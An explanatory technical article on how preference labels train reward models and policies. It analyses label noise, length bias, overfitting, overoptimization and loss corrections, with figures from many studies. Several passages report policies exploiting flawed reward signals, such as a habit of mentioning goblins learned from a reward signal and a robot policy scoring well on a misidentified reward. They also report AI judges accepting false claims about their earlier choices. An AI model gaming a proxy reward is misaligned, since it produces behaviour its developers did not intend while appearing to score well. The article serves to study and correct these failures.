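# Overfitting and bias amplification in reward models trained on synthetic or hand-crafted preference labels

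## How preference labels train a reward model, and a reward model trains a policy

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses. Developers train it on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same task with a label marking the better one. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People originally did the labelling, since they can often recognise a helpful answer without being able to write a formula for helpfulness. Developers now use other AI models, scripts and simple rules for much of the labelling. Labels from these sources are synthetic, and synthetic labels that follow from a fixed written rule are also called hand-crafted.

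*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference pairs labelled by model size. For each prompt, the developers generated one answer with Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and another with Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller from the same family. They labelled the larger model's answer as better without comparing the two. This rule is right on average, since the larger model scores 83.2 across ten benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1. Training on such pairs raised a development version of Olmo from 70.3 to 72.9 on the same benchmarks. But larger models also write longer answers, so models trained on these pairs often learned to favour length along with quality, and their own answers grew significantly longer. The developers considered this a defect for everyday chat, so they kept only chat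 pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, rebuilt a different preference dataset with the same two Qwen models and found that the answer labelled better was the longer one in 81.49% of pairs. Always picking the longer answer, regardless of content, would therefore match about four labels in five.

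### From labels to scores

To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the chance that response A beats response B to depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the score gap. Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

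loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the network gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the label favours A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if it favours B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the network gave to the opposite label, which is 0.27 if the label favours A and 0.73 if it favours B. If A is in fact the better answer, a mistaken label would therefore push the scores almost three times as hard as a correct one.

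The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. It also leaves out the reason for the preference. The network usually begins as a copy of a language model with one added layer that outputs a single number, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, so it starts with a rich representation of wording, tone, layout and length. Scoring responses by any feature that separates preferred from rejected ones in the data will lower the loss, whether or not that feature has anything to do with quality.

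### From scores to behaviour

Once the reward model is ready, the developers train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the current policy's responses. The KL weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

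This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y,

optimal policy(y | x) = starting policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Take two responses that are equally likely at the start and have a score gap of 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimization (some papers write β for the reciprocal, which reverses this). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model in practice, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers approach the solution with reinforcement learning instead, commonly with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy.

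Best-of-N uses the same scores without training the policy. The developer samples N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Because the chosen response is one of N ordinary samples, this method can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the original model. Lambert observes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N does. The limit on best-of-N helps explain this difference.

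Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [policy(y | x) / starting policy(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves a Bradley–Terry loss that contains only the policy's probabilities, and the developer can minimise it directly on the labelled pairs. The first term on the right acts as an implicit reward. Olmo 3's developers trained on their pairs this way. Because DPO and reward models fit the same formula to the same labels, experiments with DPO are also evidence about reward models. However, DPO's implicit reward cannot change without the policy changing too.

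A preference label specifies which of two responses is better, but not how far a model should move in that direction. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, whereas imitating the preferred responses would have lowered it to three. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

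### Where the labels come from

In the original arrangement, people read two responses sampled from the model and choose the better one. The first substitute for them was the AI judge, a language model that reads the responses and either picks one or rates each. Some judges follow a general instruction to find the better answer. Others apply written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which was the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data according to a textbook chapter published by Manning. Because a judge may favour whichever response comes first, NVIDIA gave its judge every comparison twice when developing Nemotron-4, swapping the order of the responses the second time. NVIDIA later used an existing reward model as the judge, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024).

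A script can assign preference labels when it can determine which response is better. For mathematics prompts with known answers, the Nemotron developers marked a correct response as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) specified the true reward, the exact quantity the robot should maximise, for three simulated robot tasks and computed every label from it. They could then compare the learned reward with the true one, which is impossible when the labels come from human taste.

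Rules such as "the larger model's answer wins" need neither a judge nor a known answer. *CodePMP* (2024) used this rule to train an explicit preference model for computer code. The method assumes that larger models in a family write better code than smaller ones, and that the difference is consistent enough to learn from. Size is a less reliable guide when the models come from different families. Curci and colleagues point out that Gemma2-2B outperforms Qwen1.5-4B with half the parameters.

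The rule has worked well within one model family. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel pairs that the rule had labelled, and the labels matched on 80.5% of them. Models trained on the two sets of labels scored similarly, averaging 63.4 with the rule's labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's across eleven benchmarks. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the result to mathematical reasoning. Training on pairs from two small models, labelled by size alone, was about as effective as training on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. However, Curci and colleagues found that the rule, applied to a single pair of models, did worse than an AI judge that ranked answers from many models. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team varied. Geng and colleagues changed only the labels when they compared the rule with GPT-4o, so any difference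 in style between the two models that wrote the responses was present in both datasets. Curci and colleagues also changed which models wrote the responses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Geng and colleagues also matched the results of a dataset that drew on many strong models and a GPT-4o judge.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use synthetic labels. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to more than $10 per prompt and AI feedback costs less than one cent. The preference data for Olmo 3's chat model covers 259,922 prompts. At Lambert's rates, labeling them would cost about $260,000 or more with people and less than $2,600 with an AI judge. AI judging can cost more than Lambert's rate. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o judging for Tülu 3, an earlier open model,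 at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts. The larger-model rule has no judging cost because it doesn't use a judge.

Cheap labels let teams build larger datasets and run many more rounds of trial and error. Scripts and rules also return the same label every time, so another team can rebuild a dataset, change one part of it and see the effect. Lambert says that AI feedback became the default after some initial debate, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

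He also passes on a rule of thumb from those debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. This is based more on folklore than on measurement, and the larger-model rule does not fit the pattern. Its labels are noisy, because the small model sometimes gives the better answer, and they are also biased towards length.

### Telling the faults apart

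Several different things can go wrong between the label and the trained policy, and they call for different remedies.

| Term | Meaning | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Wrong labels that favour no particular feature of the responses | Relabelling the same pairs reverses some labels, with no pattern to the reversals |
| Systematic label bias | A consistent tilt of the labels towards a feature that is not quality, such as length | Among equally good responses, those with the feature win well over half the time |
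| Shortcut feature | A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for the preference | A classifier that sees only this feature beats chance |
| Overfitting | Fitting particulars of the training pairs that do not hold for new pairs from the same source | Accuracy rises on the training pairs and falls on held-out pairs |
| Reward misidentification | Learning a reward that passes held-out tests but produces a badly behaved policy | The reward model scores the bad policy above a good one |
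| Overoptimization | Raising the learned score past the point where the true reward starts to fall | The learned score keeps climbing while an independent measure of quality peaks and declines |

Label noise can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the labels in a public preference dataset reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on it by only 0.9 percentage points, but measurably shrank the average score gap.

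Systematic label bias and shortcut features overlap, but a shortcut can exist even when every label is correct. In the Olmo 3 case, length would still have predicted the labels even if the larger model's answer had been better in every pair. Curci and colleagues give a formula for features that are either present or absent, such as bullet points. If the two models use the feature independently, with frequencies p and q, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability ½ + ½|p − q|. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change that figure. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often pick up such cues.

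OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

Reward misidentification is the hardest fault to catch with ordinary testing. In one task that Tien and colleagues studied, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model correctly ordered 95.4% of its training pairs and 96.6% of the test pairs, so it had not overfitted. The policy trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward.

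Overfitting happens while the reward model is learning, and developers can detect it when accuracy falls on held-out pairs from the same source. Overoptimization happens later, while the policy is learning. If developers leave the reward model unchanged during that stage, its accuracy on the held-out pairs cannot fall. A reward model that scored 95% before policy training still scores 95% afterwards, however bad the policy's answers have become, because the score is still measured on the same pairs and the policy's new responses are unlike any of them. Lambert writes that the true objective typically improves at first, then gets worse as training optimizes the policy for the proxy. He adds that a heavier KL penalty reduces the damage but may require more training steps.

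DPO combines the two stages by using one network as both policy and implicit reward, but accuracy on the preference pairs can be misleading there too. Curci and colleagues found that during training the implicit reward was about 27% more accurate on pairs from two fixed models than on judge-ranked pairs from many models. Yet training a small Olmo model on the judge-ranked pairs raised its benchmark average by 4.80 points, while training it on the fixed-model pairs lowered the average by 0.14. The responses in the fixed-model pairs were easier to tell apart, probably in large part because the two models wrote in different styles.

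## Random labelling errors and how much of them a reward model tolerates

Label noise is the easiest of these faults to analyse, because its errors largely cancel out. Suppose a labeller prefers response A to response B with probability p, and a random process then reverses each label with probability e. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the labeller preferred A and the label survived, or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. The probability of a label for A is therefore

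p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Flipping labels at random with probability e moves each preference probability p towards 0.5, but the same response remains preferred as long as e is below 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two responses is log[p/(1 − p)], so the flips shrink the gap without changing its sign. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the probability falls to 0.74 and the gap from 2.20 to 1.05.

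| Flip rate e | Probability of a label for A, if p = 0.9 | Score gap | Labels needed to detect a slight preference, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column follows from the factor 1 − 2e. The random error in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so detecting a signal 1 − 2e times as strong takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

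Random label flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, a pair with p = 0.6 keeps 59% of its gap, a pair with p = 0.99 keeps 29%, and no gap can exceed log[(1 − e)/e], or 1.39. Uniform shrinkage would do little harm by itself. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so developers could restore it by lowering β by the same factor, and best-of-N would not change because it uses only the order of the scores. The network also learns from a limited number of labels, so its scores contain chance errors, which can reverse a gap more easily once it has shrunk.

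### Experiments with flipped labels

Early results suggested that reward models can tolerate many random labelling errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. As the flip rate rose, their predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5, as the formula implies. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, this drift reduced the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

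The percentage of accuracy a reward model keeps understates the damage from labelling errors, because guessing is already right 50% of the time. A model that falls from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

*Aligning to Illusions* tracked accuracy and score gaps in two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 human-labelled training pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points but stayed above 61%. Its average score gap had already halved at a flip rate of 16.3%. Gemma's gap halved at 32.6%, although the formula predicts that a network that fitted the flipped probabilities exactly would lose half its gap by 25% at the latest. A single pass over the data may have been too short for Gemma's gaps to reach full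 size, even with clean labels.

Accuracy doesn't reflect this damage well because it depends only on the sign of each gap, which symmetric flips tend to preserve. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. At a 10% flip rate, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, though some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

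Wrong labels in the test set also make a reward model's loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. If a share t of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of t + (1 − 2t)a. With a quarter of the test labels wrong, a ten-point loss of true accuracy appears as a five-point loss.

Accuracy can fall much more steeply when the original data are good. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Accuracy fell from 83.85% to 69.41% with 20% of the training labels flipped and to 60.60% with 40%. The same model trained on HH-RLHF had much less accuracy to lose, starting at only 66.53% and falling to 64.42% with 40% of the labels flipped.

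As the label signal weakens, other influences on the scores become easier to see. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. At 50% the labels were random and the scores bunched together near zero, which brought this correlation back to 0.15. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, was 0.39, so the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. A model cannot learn a preference for length from random labels, so the ordering presumably came from the network itself or the way it processes text.

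The same study tested whether the damaged reward models made worse selections. Each model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the clean model, trained on the original labels, then scored the selections. Selection by the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while selection by the 50% model raised it by practically nothing. The comparison favours the clean model because it scored its own selections. Every damaged model's own score rose steadily with the number of responses, but this is weak evidence of false confidence because the highest of N scores tends to rise with N regardless of what the scores measure.

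Graded labels seem at first to withstand far more noise. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate each comparison on seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They then replaced some of the labels with a level drawn at random:

| Labels replaced | Preferences actually reversed (approximate) | Average RewardBench accuracy |
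|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The middle column explains much of the apparent tolerance. A random level falls on the wrong side only three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. At 100% noise, fewer than half of the labels are reversed, but the labels contain no information because the correct ones are correct only by chance.

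The researchers also moved labels up or down by a single level. With every label moved, the model scored 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels. This test reversed no preferences, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but not into its opposite. Moving three quarters of the labels gave 80.8%, lower than moving all of them, which suggests that differences of three or four points between these runs may be chance.

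### When the type of error matters

Two studies of DPO appear to disagree about whether the kind of error matters or only the number of errors. In the earlier one, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues. A reward model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, so the researchers knew which labels were wrong. They created errors in three ways:

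- flipping labels completely at random;
- drawing each label with a probability that depended on the gap in true reward, so that close pairs went wrong more often;
- adding random amounts to the true rewards before comparing them.

The three did similar harm at equal error rates. Below a 30% error rate, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is consistent with the last column of the first table, where the number of labels needed climbs steeply near 50%. Training still improved the model at an error rate of 45% but made it worse at 50%.

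In the later study, *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on HH-RLHF. They compared randomly flipping preference labels with flipping them based on response length, which made shorter responses win more often. The table gives the accuracy of the implicit reward for DPO and Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels.

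| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

These figures have no error bars, and the DPO result at 10% may partly reflect an unlucky run, since DPO did better with twice as many length-dependent flips and Dr. DPO still reached 62.1% at the 10% rate. The overall pattern is more reliable, because both methods, and a third that Cho and colleagues propose, did worse with length-dependent flips than with random ones at every rate.

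The studies differ in their models, tasks and measures of success, but probably most importantly in what the errors depend on. None of Gao and colleagues' three types of error depends on a surface feature, so all three are label noise, whereas flips chosen by length are a systematic label bias. If the longer response wins in 55% of the pairs, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers that share to 54%. Flipping the same number only where the longer response won lowers it to 45%, which turns a slight advantage for length into a slight disadvantage. Random flips below 50% preserve the sign of each preference, so they should not push a model below chance. Dr. DPO's 44.9% is below chance, so the model had learned something false from the flips.

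*Aligning to Illusions* reports another apparent exception, in which the flips depended on difficulty. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of the test pairs, nearly as many as pure noise did. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. Gao and colleagues also concentrated errors in close pairs but saw no extra harm. Their close pairs were mislabelled at most about half the time, which at worst left the labels uninformative. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed all the hardest pairs, which trains the model to prefer the wrong response.

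### How many labels are wrong in practice

Nobody knows the true error rate of a public preference dataset, because measuring it would require correct labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated it for five datasets with Cleanlab, software that flags an example when a model's predictions confidently contradict its label.

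| Dataset | Labeller | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | People | 47.77% |

The tool measures how predictable labels are, so the table does not show that AI labels are more accurate than human ones. A judge that made the same mistake every time would score very well. The datasets also have different kinds of labels. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so they evidently treated each response as a separate example. But HH-RLHF's labels are relative, so a good response that lost to a better one looks mislabelled when judged alone. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have ratings for individual responses, which suit this method better.

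Error rates can also be estimated from how often labellers disagree. Gao and colleagues collected published disagreement rates of 19–37% for crowd workers on one benchmark, 15–34% for AI judges on the same benchmark, and 21–37% for reward models across several tasks. Either side may be wrong when two labellers disagree, so the disagreement rate is not itself an error rate. If two labellers each err independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators about 63% of the time, which would put e at about 25%. *Aligning to Illusions* infers only 10–15% from the same agreement rate. If the researchers were always right, the annotators' error rate would be 37%.

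Many of these disagreements may concern pairs without a clear winner. The human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* used a test of "choice blindness" from psychology. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. In four cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and often praised details found only in the response they had rejected. Ordinary labelling systems record the first click, so such a swap would not create a wrong label, but the low detection rate suggests that many of the preferences were weak. The workers agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

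AI judges varied more. When the experimenter calmly and falsely told fifteen language models that they had picked the other response, nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models had first answered with only a label, and so had no earlier reasoning to read, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others rejected it almost every time, with or without the reasoning.

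### Correcting the loss for flips

Developers who know the flip rate can allow for it in training. Write ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) for the ordinary loss, where g is the score gap in favour of the response labelled better. A wrong label turns ℓ(g) into ℓ(−g). The corrected loss subtracts the expected effect of such reversals:

corrected loss(g) = [(1 − e)ℓ(g) − eℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2e)

To check it, let g be the gap in the correct direction. The label is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the average is

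(1 − e) × corrected loss(g) + e × corrected loss(−g)

The terms in ℓ(−g) cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²]ℓ(g)/(1 − 2e), which equals ℓ(g), the loss on a clean label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this correction to DPO in 2024 and named it robust DPO. Label smoothing, a more familiar technique, adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it.

The correction is exact only on average over random label errors, and most datasets have one label per pair. At e = 0.2 the loss weights are 1.33 and −0.33. At e = 0.4 they are 3 and −2, so random errors in individual labels affect the loss much more. The negative term also means that the loss on a single pair keeps falling as its reward gap grows, so a network that can memorise its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening those gaps.

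Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proposed a loss without a negative term. It amounts to building the flips into the prediction. If σ(g) is the probability of the preference before any flip, the recorded label has probability (1 − e)σ(g) + eσ(−g). Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives their unbiased reward loss:

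loss(g) = −log [(exp(g) + a) / (exp(g) + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e)

This loss gives little weight to labels that the network confidently contradicts. Suppose the network scores one response higher by 3 and the label favours the other. The gradient with respect to the score gap is 0.95 in magnitude under the ordinary loss and 0.12 under the new loss at e = 0.2. The smaller gradient helps if the label is wrong, but it slows the correction if the network is wrong.

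Wang and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that choice with the starting model's default answer. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate averaged over two datasets and flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40% was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with the subtracting correction and 79.4% with the new loss. In DPO training, the two corrections raised the average from 71.4% to 84.7% and 85.9%. Zhang and colleagues also had mixed results with the subtracting correction in reward models. It raised average accuracy from 67.82% to 70.00% when 20% of labels were flipped, but lowered it from 62.83% to 62.31% at 40%.

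Outside such experiments, the flip rate is unknown. Labels that favour A 74% of the time could mean that 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are flipped, or that 74% prefer A and every label is correct. Wang and colleagues tune the parameter a, which requires a trustworthy measure of the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data, though this check is only as reliable as the new labels.

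Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm to their loss, but the proof assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better. When people genuinely disagree, the loss corrects for their disagreement as if it were labelling error. Suppose people split 70–30 and no labels are flipped. A developer who sets e = 0.2 will get a gap of 1.61 instead of the correct 0.85, and any real majority of 80% or more would require an infinite gap.

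Errors that depend on the pair cause a more serious failure. A labeller might err 20% of the time overall but 60% of the time on one kind of pair. If the true preference on such a pair is 0.9, the labels favour the right response only 42% of the time. Correcting for a 20% flip rate lowers this to 37%, further from the true value. Wang and colleagues extend their proof to varying error rates by setting e as high as the worst pair requires, but this works only if every pair's rate is below one half.

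Other methods try to find the bad labels individually. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs with small gaps in true reward, which helped when errors clustered in close pairs but not when labels were flipped at random. Outside simulations, a developer would have to estimate those gaps. Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models, each selecting its lowest-loss pairs to train the other. With 40% of HH-RLHF's labels flipped, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.42% to 74.36%. A single model that filtered its own data reached only 67.56%, probably because it kept the pairs that agreed with its existing mistakes.

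Pan and colleagues instead compare each label with those of responses with similar meaning, and exclude a chosen share of the labels, starting with the worst fit. On HelpSteer with flipped labels, this reduced the squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, while a standard correction based on uniform error rates reached 0.080. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a real pattern in the data. If an AI judge prefers the longer answer in thousands of similar pairs, its mistakes are consistent with one another, and correct labels are the most likely to look out of place.

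## Overfitting: memorised pairs and score gaps that grow without limit

A reward model can overfit even when its labels are perfectly consistent, because the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite solution only when some labels for a pair disagree. If a share p of the labels favour response A over response B, the score gap that minimises the loss is log[p/(1 − p)]. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so p is 0 or 1 and this gap is infinite. More labels from a fixed rule or a fully repeatable AI judge would not make it finite, since each would match the first.

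When every label for a pair favours response A, the loss is −log σ(g), where g is A's score minus the other response's score. The gradient shrinks as this gap widens but never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap further, though more and more slowly. If training could adjust the gap directly, reaching a gap of 10 would take about 145 times as long as reaching 5. The final gap therefore depends on when developers stop training and how easily the network can separate the two responses, as well as on the quality of the responses.

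The network's shared weights limit many score gaps. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, widening the gap in one tends to narrow it in the other, which is how randomly flipped labels average out. A network large enough to memorise each pair can widen both gaps at once, and it then assigns as high a probability to a wrong label as to a correct one.

Oversized score gaps affect the policy strongly, because its odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the lower-scoring one grow exponentially with the gap. Raising β would cancel this only if every gap grew by the same factor, but they don't, because some pairs are much easier to separate than others.

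Very one-sided pairs also give poor estimates of how large a score gap should be, because near certainty a small error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the gap. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The larger-model rule does nearly the opposite when it pairs a model's response with one from a model fifty times smaller.

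### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each certain label with a slightly uncertain one. With a smoothing parameter s of 0.1, training treats the preferred response as only 90% likely to be the better one:

loss(g) = −(1 − s) log σ(g) − s log σ(−g)

The effect is the same as having many labels for the pair, with a share 1 − s favouring the preferred response. The loss is therefore lowest at a score gap of log[(1 − s)/s], which for s = 0.1 is log 9, or about 2.2.

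| Score gap | Ordinary loss | Loss with smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

The smoothed loss equals the average loss that random flips at rate s would produce. Smoothing therefore limits the effect of a wrong label without correcting it. With s = 0.1, the score gap that minimises the loss on a mislabelled pair is −2.2 instead of minus infinity, so with β = 1 the optimal policy would favour the wrong response by a factor of 9 at most. The drawback is that every pair gets the same target, whether one response is slightly better or far better.

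### Replacing labels with the model's own predictions

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, proposed a method in which the amount of smoothing depends on how much evidence there is for each comparison. They began with a multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem with a few fixed options, or arms, in place of prompts and responses. In their example, arm 1 has a true reward of 1 and arms 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0, so arm 1 should win 73% of its comparisons with either. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 but only one between arms 1 and 3.

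The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap. The single comparison gives an infinite gap, with a 27% chance that it favours arm 3. If it does, a policy trained without a KL penalty would choose arm 3 every time and receive no reward. Zhu and his co-authors prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-armed problem in which this failure has a probability of at least 9%. The probability approaches 100% as the number of rarely compared arms grows.

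Stopping training early avoids some of these problems. After one gradient step from equal scores, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Arm 1 would typically have about 462 more wins than losses, while arm 3 could have at most one more, so arm 1 would rank first even if arm 3 had won the only comparison between them. This may explain why developers often train reward models for a single pass through the data (one epoch). However, the score gaps after one step depend on how often each arm appeared as well as how good it was.

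Iterative data smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels along the way:

1. Start with the original labels, which give each preferred response a probability of 1.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Replace each label with a weighted average of its old value and the model's predicted probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data.

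In the language-model experiments, the model's prediction had a weight of 0.7 in the new label. If the model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The score gap that minimises the loss for that pair is then 0.94 instead of infinity.

The method works because labels and score gaps change at different speeds. In the bandit, each comparison of two arms moves the gap between their scores a little, so the gap changes faster for pairs that appear more often, while all labels change at the same rate. The gap for a common pair gets close to its true value before the labels have moved much, whereas the labels for a rare pair drift towards 0.5 before the gap has grown, so the two scores stay nearly equal.

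The developer still has to stop training in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if training continued indefinitely, the labels and predictions would move each other towards 0.5 until every score gap was zero. They also tried a variant without this problem, but it performed worse in practice and still overfitted.

The collapse to zero depends on some comparisons disagreeing. If a rule or judge always favours the same arm, the same equations have a different outcome, in which the label and the prediction move towards each other and stop where they meet. If the gap initially moves k times as fast as the label (measured by the step sizes in the equations), it settles at the value that satisfies

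g × (1 + exp(g)) = k

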